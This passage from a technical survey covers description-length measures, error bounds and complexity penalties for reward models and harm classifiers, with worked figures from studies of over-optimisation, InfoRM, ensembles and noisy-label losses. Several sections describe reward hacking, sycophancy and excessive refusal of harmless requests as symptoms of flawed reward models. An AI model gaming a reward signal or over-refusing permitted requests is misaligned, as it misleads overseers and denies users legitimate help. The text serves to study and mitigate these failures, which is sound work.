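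Two models with the same number of parameters can also differ greatly in what they can fit. Grünwald describes two formulas from psychology, Stevens' and Fechner's, that relate perceived brightness to light intensity using two parameters each. When researchers generated small samples from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to them, the wrong formula, Stevens', fitted better in 67% of the trials. It is more flexible, so it fits random variation more easily. Later versions of the theory penalize a model for that flexibility instead of for its number of parameters.

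A developer who trains a harm classifier usually starts from an existing language model. The sender and the receiver can both have that model before any label is sent, so its billions of parameters add nothing to the description length. The measurement needs to cover only what the harm labels add.

### Predicting each label from those before it

The prequential code measures this without describing the weights. ("Prequential" is a contraction of "predictive" and "sequential".) The sender and receiver start with the same model and the same training procedure. The model predicts the first label, and the sender transmits the label at a cost of −log₂ of the probability it received. Both then train on that label and go on to the next. The total is

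L(labels) = Σ −log₂ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all earlier prompts and labels)

The receiver repeats every training step, so it ends up with the trained model as well as all the labels. The code discourages overfitting because the model predicts each label before training on it, so memorising earlier labels helps only if it improves later predictions.

A model that only counts labels illustrates the arithmetic. It predicts "harmful" with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of harmful labels among the n so far. Without the added 1 and 2, it would give "harmful" a probability of zero after two harmless labels, and a harmful third label would take infinitely many bits to encode. Ten harmless labels in a row take 3.5 bits. Five harmless and five harmful labels take 11.4 bits, slightly more than the 10 bits needed to send them without a model.

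Now suppose that some of 100 questions about killing computer processes involve ventilators, and that those questions are all correctly labelled harmful. The developer can keep one count for all 100 questions or a separate count for the ventilator questions.

| Ventilator questions among the 100 | One count | Separate counts | Bits available to state the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
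| 5 | 32.8 | 9.2 | 23.7 |

With five examples, an exception that takes 20 bits to state is worth making. A language model that already associates ventilators with patients might need far fewer. If it predicts "harmful" for the first ventilator question before seeing any label for one, encoding that label takes less than a bit and the model has no exception to learn.

For a network, the description length can be calculated from the training log. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026; three of the four authors work at Anthropic) adds up the loss on each batch just before the model trains on it. Reward models usually go through their preference pairs only once, so adding up their ordinary training loss gives this total. An average loss of 0.5 with natural logarithms is 0.72 bits per pair, compared with 1 bit for guessing. The total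 depends on the order of the pairs, so models should be compared using the same order or an average over several orders.

Two recent measures subtract the final model's loss from that total to isolate what the model learned. Donoway and colleagues subtract its loss on new data and call the result the excess description length. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) subtract its loss on the training data and call the result the regret.

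Suppose encoding 10,000 preference pairs takes 8,000 bits on the reward model's first training pass. After several more passes, the model's loss is 0.7 bits per pair on new data and 0.1 on the training data, or 7,000 and 1,000 bits over 10,000 pairs. The excess description length is 8,000 − 7,000 = 1,000 bits, and the regret is 8,000 − 1,000 = 7,000 bits. The 6,000-bit difference is the gap between the two per-pair losses multiplied by the number of pairs. Roughly, the model learned 1,000 bits that help it with new pairs and 6,000 that help only with the training pairs.

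The contrast is sharpest for random labels. Donoway and colleagues explain that the excess description length of such labels is near zero, because nothing in them carries over to new data. A network that memorised them all would still have a regret close to one bit per label. Donoway and colleagues also find that structure on rare inputs adds proportionally little to excess description length, so a developer who relied on this measure would undervalue the pathogen clause, as would one who relied on the two-part code.

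Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the expected regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. They trained 540 classifiers on one standard image collection and 99 on another. On the first, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap in loss between new and training data, while an existing estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25. Some of the 0.92 correlation is built in, because the gap is part of the regret. One condition of the proof also fails when a network memorises so strongly that its weights nearly identify the training labels, the case that matters most when labels are wrong. Yang and colleagues leave language data and transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to future work.

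### Bounds on the error

A description length can also give a guarantee. If a rule takes L bits to state and was trained on m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + √[ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ]

"True error" means disagreement with new labels from the same source, so labellers' shared mistakes count as correct answers.

Suppose the original rule in the worked example takes 300 bits and δ is 5%. With 10,000 prompts, the bound is 11.3% for the original rule and 13.9% once the developer adds the 200-bit clause that fixes 40 mistakes. The clause weakens the guarantee even though it shortens the total message. With a million prompts and the same error rates, the bounds are 2.03% and 1.97%, so the clause strengthens the guarantee. Such bounds hold for the worst case and are poor guides to individual exceptions.

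For a network, L can be the size of a compressed version, and the formula then uses the compressed version's training error. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") use a distribution over trained models instead of a single model. They replace L ln 2 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved that distribution from a prior chosen before seeing the data. A network whose weights could change considerably without affecting its predictions has a small divergence, however many weights it has. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) cites recent PAC-Bayes bounds that are informative even for language models with billions of parameters.

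Cao applies these tools to human feedback. In this model a person's values pass through a judgement and then through a label, and each stage can carry only a limited amount of information. If there are M distinguishable targets and the feedback carries at most C bits about which one is right, then for the simplest kind of loss

error ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 targets and 4 bits of feedback, the error is at least 50%. Cao stresses that collecting more labels cannot lower this floor. This is because the model assumes a new target for every item and one piece of feedback about it. If all the labels express a single written policy, information about the policy accumulates across labels, and the floor doesn't apply in this form.

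Cao also derives a ceiling by arguing that the limited feedback restricts the divergence in the PAC-Bayes bound. The restriction is weak because the divergence can still grow in proportion to the number of labels, so the term under the square root doesn't shrink as data accumulates. If each label carries one bit, that term alone allows an error of 59%, which is worse than guessing between two answers. More usefully, Cao suggests that once a model has extracted what the feedback reveals about people's values, further training can only fit the labellers' habits. Cao links this form of overfitting to sycophancy, the tendency of assistant models to tell users what they want to hear. The paper doesn't measure the capacity of any real feedback process.

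### Information kept in a representation

Another substitute for counting parameters is the amount of information that a network's internal representation keeps about its input. Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, describe the trade-off as maximising

I(U; Y) − β I(U; X)

where X is the input, Y the label, U the representation and I the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A larger β favours a simpler representation. This can also serve as a training penalty for reward models. A representation that keeps only the target of the word "kill" and discards the rest of the prompt has low complexity, and it also loses the purpose of the question.

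A simple representation doesn't guarantee a simple model. Yang and colleagues cite a network whose representation looks highly compressed even though the part that computes it has memorised the training labels. The remedy is to add a penalty for how much that part depends on the training data, and they show that the description length of the weights is an upper bound on this penalty. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, observe that most methods of this kind are heuristic and that little is known about their guarantees.

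### Use in practice

According to Grünwald, work on the minimum description length principle has concentrated on choosing between models. Language researchers later applied it in two studies of models and datasets. In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov applied prequential coding to probes, small classifiers that test whether a language model's internal states contain a property such as a word's part of speech. A probe can reach high accuracy on arbitrary labels by memorising them, so accuracy alone was misleading. Arbitrary labels took more bits to transmit than real ones because the probe needed more examples to learn them.

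Ethan Perez, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho applied the method to datasets in 2021 and called this Rissanen Data Analysis. They compared the prequential code length of a dataset's labels with and without extra help for the model, such as answers to simpler sub-questions. If the help shortens the code, it is useful for predicting those labels.

Training methods that draw on the principle often leave out the term that is hardest to compute. In *Learning Options via Compression*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) penalised the number of bits needed to describe a simulated agent's behaviour as a sequence of reusable skills. They left out the description length of the network that carried out the skills, because computing its true value is, in their words, "a tall order".

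No deployed harm classifier or reward model is publicly known to use a full description-length criterion, which counts the bits needed to describe both the model and its mistakes. Companies publish little about how they choose among models, so some may use one privately. The closest recent work, by Cao and by Donoway and colleagues, consists of theory and toy models.

A developer could use existing tools to test whether the labels support a single exception. They would train the classifier twice on the same prompts in the same order, once with a marker showing which prompts fall under the exception and once without it, and compare the summed losses. If the marker saves 300 bits and stating the exception takes 200, the labels support it. Someone would still have to check those labels against the written policy, since a marker for a consistent labelling mistake would also save bits.

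## Complexity penalties in reward models

Developers limit the complexity of a reward model with methods that take less computation than calculating description length, such as stopping training early, adding noise to an internal representation or averaging several models. Researchers usually judge these methods by how an assistant model behaves after training against the reward model, which combines the effects of two separate problems.

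### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Overfitting arises while the reward model trains on the preference labels, whereas over-optimisation arises later, when the assistant model trains against the finished reward model. A reward model that has memorised a thousand flipped labels has overfitted even if no assistant model is ever trained against it, and over-optimisation can occur even when every label is correct.

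Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation with correct labels. Having people judge responses throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and optimised an assistant model against each proxy. Because the gold model defined true quality, they could track true quality at every stage.

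They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised assistant model and the original. With the original model's average score set to zero, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: true score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β log d)

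A larger α means faster initial improvement, and a larger β means the improvement fades sooner. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the true score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Responses per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
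| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and selects the one that the proxy reward model scores highest. Beyond n = 147, true quality falls as n increases, although the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

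For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the decline after it is slower. At twice the peak distance, the best-of-n formula gives a true score of zero, while the reinforcement learning formula still gives 61% of its peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than guessing. The size of the assistant model mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, though the researchers tried only those two sizes.

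### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Held-out pairs usually come from the original assistant model, so they measure how well the reward model ranks typical responses. Optimisation selects the responses with the highest scores, and some of those score highly only because of the reward model's errors. If a reward model greatly overrates one response in 1,000, its held-out accuracy hardly changes. But a sample of 10 responses has about a 1% chance of containing an overrated one, and a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance.

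Gao and colleagues use the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as an example. With ten responses to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, whose proxy score was almost four times that of "A sponge" but whose gold score was −0.34. Results for single questions don't follow the average curve closely, and with 30,000 responses the proxy picked a fairly good answer about a pothole.

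Part of the problem is ordinary selection on noise. If a proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions, then the share of a score advantage that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the error has half the variance of quality, a response that scores 3 points above the mean is, on average, only 2 points above it in true quality. Selection on this kind of noise wastes some of the optimisation, but it never makes true quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses that differ from the training data. If longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even those far longer than any it trained on.

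Retraining the reward model on responses from the current assistant model should reduce this second problem. If α and β stay constant, dividing a distance d into k rounds of reinforcement learning, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the true score. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it.

Held-out loss is still of some use to a developer. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. Their design leaves out labelling mistakes, which later studies added. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with open models and flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the same noise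 rate and found that the noise made training against an ordinary reward model much less stable.

### Early stopping, batching, weight decay and low-rank updates

The simplest way to limit overfitting is to train for fewer epochs. In one test by Gao and colleagues, four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons scored substantially higher. The validation loss was 0.684 for the four passes and 0.655 for the larger dataset, compared with 0.693 for guessing. The extra passes did no harm in this test, but they give a model more chances to memorise wrong labels. Training for one pass is a precaution rather than a universal rule, and Coste and colleagues trained for five epochs.

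InstructGPT's reward model overfit because one pass over the comparison pairs can amount to several passes over the responses. When a labeller ranks nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so if the pairs are scattered through the training data, the model trains on every response eight times in a single epoch. OpenAI's remedy was to batch all 36 pairs together, so that the model processes each response only once and the pairs produce one combined update. Batching doesn't correct errors in the ranking. If a labeller puts the best response last by mistake, eight of the 36 pairs are wrong, and they all enter the same update.

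Weight decay adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the total loss, so large weights need support from many labels. In a simplified case, one weight affects only the pairs that belong to an exception, and the general rule favours the other response by a gap g. Minimising the loss then reverses the rule for those pairs only if

(labels for the exception) − (labels against it) > 2λg

With g = 2 and λ = 5, correct labels must outnumber wrong ones by more than 20. An exception with 27 correct labels and 3 wrong ones passes, but one with 15 correct labels and no wrong ones doesn't. A single label is not enough, whether it is wrong or correctly marks a real exception. The threshold is less exact in a neural network, where exceptions share weights with everything else.

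Low-rank updates restrict how the weights can change. LoRA, the common method, keeps the original weights fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. But at 16 bits each, those numbers take up about a million bits, and 40,000 preference labels can be stored in 40,000 bits, so the restriction doesn't rule out memorisation.

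Experiments suggest that low-rank updates give limited protection against label noise. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary reward model with low-rank updates on 40,000 pairs, starting from Google's small Gemma 2 model. Flipping 25% of the labels reduced its average RewardBench score from 75.7% to 67.5%, and its reasoning score from 75.0% to 53.0%.

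### The information bottleneck in InfoRM

InfoRM applies the information bottleneck to reward models by adding a noisy step between the language model's last internal state and the score. It works as follows:

1. The language model reads a prompt and response and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of several dimensions. In the researchers' tests, 128 dimensions worked best.
2. The system draws a random number for each dimension from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. These numbers form the latent representation S.
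3. A small network, the decoder, turns S into a score.
4. The Bradley–Terry loss compares the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, as usual.

With X for the responses and Y for the preference label, training aims to maximise

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

This is the information bottleneck's usual trade-off, except that the second term counts only the information in S about the responses that the label doesn't already provide. Here β sets the penalty on that extra information and is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves. At β = 0, training can shrink the noise until the bottleneck has no effect. If β is very large, S becomes pure noise and the scores carry no information about the responses. The best value in Miao and colleagues' tests was 0.1.

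Neither term can be calculated exactly, because that would require the full distribution of possible responses. Training therefore maximises a lower bound, which follows in three steps. First, S depends on the label only through the responses, so I(X; S | Y) equals I(X; S) − I(S; Y) and is never larger than I(X; S), which can replace it. Second, the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the labels is, up to a constant, a lower bound on I(S; Y). Third, the average KL divergence between the distribution of S for each response and a fixed standard normal distribution is an upper bound on I(X; S). The resulting loss for a pair is

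loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) + β [ KL(chosen) + KL(rejected) ]

For a dimension with mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence is ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²). A dimension with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has zero divergence and carries no information about the response. Moving the mean to 3 for one response, so that the decoder can recognise it, raises the divergence to 4.5. At β = 0.1, this adds 0.45 to the loss. In the earlier example about old medicines, the flipped label had a loss of 2.127 and the correct one 0.127. A marker that let the model fit the flipped label would therefore reduce the loss by about 2, more than the 0.45 it adds. At β = 0.5, the marker would add 2.25, slightly more than the reduction.

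This penalty applies to every response that uses the marker. If ten pairs share the marker, both the benefit of an exception and its penalty are ten times as large, so additional labels don't make the exception easier to justify. A description-length penalty counts a clause only once, so additional labels do help justify it. The bottleneck therefore limits how much information about each response the score can carry, but the language model that computes S can still contain any number of exceptions.

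InfoRM's information bottleneck can keep shortcuts that predict the labels well. If labellers usually prefer longer responses, length helps predict their labels, and the bottleneck discards it only if it adds little to the prediction from other features. In practice, Miao and colleagues found that assistant models trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than those trained against an ordinary reward model. They also report fewer refusals of harmless requests, but support this with case studies rather than a measured rate.

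In the InfoRM paper's simulation with 25% of labels flipped, the true score of an assistant model trained against an ordinary reward model eventually fell, while the score of one trained against InfoRM kept improving. Another experiment used real human preferences for training, and GPT-4 compared the resulting assistant models on prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The model trained with InfoRM won 54.2% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model, lost 13.3%, and tied the rest.

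### Outliers as a sign of reward hacking

Reward hacking is another name for over-optimisation, and often refers to the behaviour that earns the undeserved score. Miao and colleagues found that reward-hacked responses tend to lie far from ordinary ones in InfoRM's latent representation. To compute their Cluster Separation Index, they sort the trained assistant model's responses into clusters and measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response by the original model. They then multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and add up the results.

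If 100 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If ten of them move to a cluster at a distance of 20, the index rises to 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 20 = 245. In one training run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when the outliers appeared. A developer could stop training at such a jump. Distances in an ordinary reward model's internal state were a less reliable guide.

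*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaces its predecessor's clusters with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much ordinary responses vary in each direction. A shift of 3 units counts as 1 in a direction where they typically vary by 3, and as 6 where they vary by 0.5. If ordinary responses follow a multivariate normal distribution, a standard test gives the probability that one of them would have a distance at least that large. The method flags responses for which this probability is below, for example, 1%, and tracks the share of flagged responses during training. At that threshold, it would flag about 1% of ordinary responses by chance.

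Miao and colleagues use the same distance as a penalty, subtracting a multiple of it from each score to discourage the assistant model from producing outliers. This constrains the assistant model but does not change the reward model's complexity.

Both papers used GPT-4 to identify hacked responses by looking for known symptoms, including excessive caution, ignoring the request and repetition, so the evidence covers only those symptoms. Outliers might include new kinds of good answers and exclude dangerous answers that look like ordinary helpful ones.

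### Keeping a text-generation loss

Rui Yang and colleagues proposed a different restraint in 2024, which they called regularising hidden states. In a reward model, the scoring layer usually replaces the layer that generates text, and training it can distort the internal states that the language model learned from large amounts of text. Yang and colleagues keep both layers and train them together:

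loss = (1 − a) × preference loss + a × text-generation loss

The number a sets the balance between the preference loss and the text-generation loss. The internal states must remain useful for writing text, so training can't reshape them entirely around the preference labels. The penalty mainly limits broad changes. Memorising one mislabelled pair may hardly affect text generation, and would then add little to the penalty. In one version, the text-generation loss trains the model to write the chosen response, so a flipped label also affects that loss.

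Duan and colleagues compared this version with an ordinary reward model and with their own Bayesian method. All three started from the original Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy after training on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, first with the original labels and then with 25% of them flipped. HHH-Alignment is a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

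| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | RewardBench | RewardBench safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8%, 66.0% | 70.3%, 61.5% | 64.5%, 61.1% | 59.9%, 54.9% |
| With text-generation loss | 71.5%, 71.1% | 78.7%, 76.0% | 66.8%, 65.0% | 69.5%, 74.3% |
| Bayesian non-negative | 74.2%, 71.8% | 83.6%, 78.3% | 72.5%, 67.6% | 80.9%, 78.1% |

The text-generation loss reduced the damage from flipped labels. On HHH-Alignment, accuracy fell by 2.7 points with the loss, compared with 8.8 without it. Smaller differences may be due to chance, since some scores improved when labels were flipped. The safety score rose by 4.8 points after a quarter of the labels were flipped, and with 400,000 pairs the same method scored higher on Unified-Feedback with flipped labels (75.3%) than with the original labels (73.2%).

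### Bayesian non-negative reward models

The Bayesian model of Duan and colleagues calculates a score from 1,024 factors. Each response has a strength θ for every factor, and each factor has a weight Φ that is the same for all responses:

score = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄

No strength or weight can be negative. Suppose one factor tracks useful safety advice and has a weight of 1.5, while another tracks length and has a weight of 0, so length does not affect any score. A response with strengths of 2 for advice and 3 for length scores 3, while a longer response with less advice and strengths of 1 and 5 scores 1.5.

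The prior for both strengths and weights is a Gamma distribution. The published algorithm uses Gamma(1, 1), whose density is e^−x, so the prior favors small values. Exact Bayesian inference isn't feasible at this scale, so the model learns approximate distributions and draws values from them during training. The objective rewards predicting the labels and subtracts a complexity penalty, which is η times the KL divergence between these distributions and the prior.

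The Bayesian model had the highest accuracy in nearly every column of the table, with or without flipped labels. Flipping labels lowered its RewardBench accuracy by 4.9 points, compared with 3.4 for the ordinary model, so its lead does not come mainly from resisting noise. Much of the improvement may come from the non-negative factors and random sampling rather than from the prior. Reducing η from its preferred value of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ gave 72.7% on RewardBench, about the same as the 72.5% in the table, although it lowered average accuracy across four tests.

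On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the method reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.488 to 0.123. Accuracy on those pairs rose by only 2.7 points, to about 36%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Removing most of the correlation with length was evidently not enough to make the model rank these pairs correctly.

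Gains were also small when Duan and colleagues applied the method to a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters, using higher-quality data. The model's average RewardBench score rose from 93.1% to 93.6%, while its safety score fell from 92.7% to 92.6%. An assistant model trained against this reward model was then compared with its version from before that training. It won 51% of the comparisons and lost 31%, as judged by two human experts. This doesn't show how much better the method is than training against an ordinary reward model.

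Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 describe what the most heavily weighted factors represent. Factors for refusing unsafe requests and for complying with them appeared in all five training runs, which included another language model and another dataset. Other factors, such as one for concise mathematical answers, were missing from some runs. Readable factors can help a developer find a bad general pattern. They are less useful for finding exceptions, because a full language model computes each θ. That model could learn to weaken the refusal factor for nurses, or for one memorised prompt, without any change to Φ.

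### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models without making any of them less complex. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, each with different random starting values for the scoring layer and a different order of examples. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The scores below are invented and use λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for best-of-n.

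| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −2.5 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The mean ranks the second response above the good one, but the other two methods don't. All three methods rank the third response first because the five models make the same mistake, as will often happen when they learn from the same wrong labels.

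In the experiments, ensembles improved the final true score for best-of-n by about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with a quarter of them flipped. With flipped labels, the mean still led to over-optimisation, but the other two methods didn't. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues also concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

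Models in an ensemble may also disagree because only some of them have learned a real exception. If only one of the five models has learned that clinicians need a direct answer about a lethal dose, using the lowest score will favour a refusal. Coste and colleagues note that the method can reduce performance because it is so cautious, but they did not measure its effect on rare cases.

### The KL penalty

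The KL penalty restrains the assistant model instead of the reward model. During reinforcement learning, it subtracts a charge from the score of each response:

reward = score − λ log(new probability / original probability)

If training reaches the optimum, the probability of a response is proportional to its original probability times e^(score/λ). Suppose the original assistant model gives a bad response 1 time in 1,000, and the reward model scores it 1 point above all the others. With λ = 0.2, the probability of the bad response rises to about 13%. With λ = 0.01, the assistant model gives it almost every time. The penalty limits a response that really is 1 point better just as strongly.

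Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. The true score depended only on how far the assistant model had moved from its starting point, and the penalty made it stop sooner. They warned that this result could depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues, whose data had 25% flipped labels, needed a penalty weight of λ = 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation with a single reward model, and this weight significantly reduced the final true score. With an ensemble that used the lowest score or the variance, λ = 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce the score. In Miao and colleagues' simulation, results worsened when λ rose above 0.001, so a value that works in one setup may work poorly in another.

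The KL penalty is a strong competitor to InfoRM on harm. The 2025 paper compared assistant models trained against InfoRM without a penalty to models trained against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. For each comparison, GPT-4 either picked the better response or called a tie.

| Language model | Helpfulness prompts: InfoRM won, lost | Harmlessness prompts: InfoRM won, lost |
|---|---|---|
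| Llama 2 7B | 64.4%, 9.9% | 34.9%, 28.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5%, 9.1% | 37.6%, 32.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1%, 12.1% | 25.1%, 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1%, 14.7% | 29.7%, 37.8% |

InfoRM was much better on helpfulness prompts but had no consistent advantage on harmlessness prompts. On harmlessness, the Qwen model trained with InfoRM won 69.7% to 5.9% against one trained with an ordinary reward model and no penalty, but it lost to one trained with the ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. When Miao and colleagues added their distance penalty to InfoRM, it narrowly beat the ordinary model with the KL penalty, 33.9% to 27.1%.

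### Which errors each method removes

The experiments mostly measure average performance, so the table combines their results with what follows from how each method works.

| Method | Errors it reduces | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer epochs, batching by prompt | Memorised labels | Mistakes that recur across many prompts |
| Weight decay | Isolated wrong labels | Wrong labels that many similar pairs share |
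| Low-rank updates | Some complicated changes to the weights | Much of the effect of random flips |
| InfoRM | Reliance on details that predict little | Shortcuts that predict the labels well |
| Text-generation loss | Damage to what the language model already knew | Memorised pairs that barely affect text generation |
| Bayesian non-negative model | Reliance on general features such as length | Mistakes in how the language model computes the factors |
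| Ensemble | High scores from only some of the models | Mistakes that all the models share |
| KL penalty | Large shifts towards overrated responses | The wrong scores themselves, and bad responses that were already common |

Because the methods address different errors, combining them can help. On harmlessness prompts, an assistant model trained with an ensemble of InfoRM models won 52.5% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary ensemble and lost 12.4%.

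Ensembles and KL penalties, even when combined, do not correct a consistent bias in the labels, and neither does a description-length penalty. If labellers always prefer responses that refuse nurses' questions about lethal doses, every member of an ensemble will learn that preference. If the original assistant model already refused most of these questions, the KL penalty will help preserve the refusals.

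## Training losses and data repair for wrong labels

Developers can also reduce the effect of wrong labels without making a reward model less flexible. They can change the loss so that one wrong label has less effect, or remove, down-weight or rewrite suspect labels. Every such method relies on an assumption about which labels are likely to be wrong, and correct labels on real exceptions often fit that description.

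### Smoothed and corrected losses

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly doubtful. Let ε be the share of preference pairs with flipped labels, and let z be the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the other. The smoothed loss is

loss = (1 − ε) × [−log σ(z)] + ε × [−log σ(−z)]

With ε = 0.1, the loss on a pair is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where σ(z) = 0.9, so training doesn't make the model more confident than that. A flexible model can still fit a flipped label, but only up to a gap of 2.2 in the wrong direction.

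Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that smoothing biases the loss, because its average over noisy labels differs from the loss on correct ones. They propose a corrected version:

loss = { (1 − ε) × [−log σ(z)] − ε × [−log σ(−z)] } / (1 − 2ε)

If flips occur at random at the rate ε, the average of this loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss on the correct labels. Another option, forward correction, applies the flips to the model's prediction:

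loss = −log[ (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z) ]

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes on the scores for the earlier pair of responses about old medicines, which the reward model ranks correctly with a score gap of 2. The last column gives the average push towards the correct ranking when 10% of the labels on similar pairs are flipped. The bottom row is a symmetric loss, explained below.

| Loss | Push from a correct label | Push from a flipped label | Average push |
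|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.019 |
| Label smoothing | 0.019 | 0.781 | −0.061 |
| Forward correction | 0.104 | 0.430 | 0.051 |
| Ray Chowdhury's correction | 0.244 | 1.006 | 0.119 |
| Sigmoid | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.084 |

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the flipped labels cancel most of the push from the correct ones. Smoothing makes the average push negative because it lowers the best gap for these pairs from 2.2 to 1.5. Ray Chowdhury's correction restores the average push to 0.119, its value under the Bradley–Terry loss with no flips.

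That correction works on average, so it needs a model that treats similar pairs alike. A model that can single out one pair can lower the corrected loss on that pair without limit by widening the gap. The correction removes a bias but increases the incentive to memorise, so developers would still need early stopping or some other restraint.

It also needs more data. Under simplifying assumptions, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error is at most proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n), for a flip rate of ε, d parameters and n pairs. At a flip rate of 40%, the first factor is 5, so keeping the same bound takes 25 times as many pairs as with clean labels. The developer also has to know ε. They tune it by cross-validation, which is risky if the validation labels contain the same pattern of mistakes.

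### Symmetric losses

Nishimori and colleagues use losses that don't require knowing the flip rate. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K for every gap z. The sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = σ(−z), is symmetric with K = 1. The Bradley–Terry loss is not symmetric because its sum changes with the gap, from 1.39 at a gap of 0 to 4.04 at a gap of 4.

Suppose labellers flip every label with the same probability q, and let z now be the gap in favour of the response that really is better. Then

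expected loss = (1 − q) ℓ(z) + q ℓ(−z)

= (1 − q) ℓ(z) + q [K − ℓ(z)]

= (1 − 2q) ℓ(z) + qK

Averaged over all pairs, the loss on noisy labels is (1 − 2q) times the loss on correct labels, plus qK. The term qK is the same for every model, and 1 − 2q is positive when q is below one half, so the model with the lowest loss on correct labels also has the lowest expected loss on noisy ones. Counting mistakes is a symmetric loss with K = 1, so random flips in a validation set don't change which classifier has the lower expected error.

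The result concerns expected loss, so it holds with unlimited data. On a finite dataset, a flexible model can still memorise flipped labels. A symmetric loss also recovers only the ranking of responses, not how much better one is than another.

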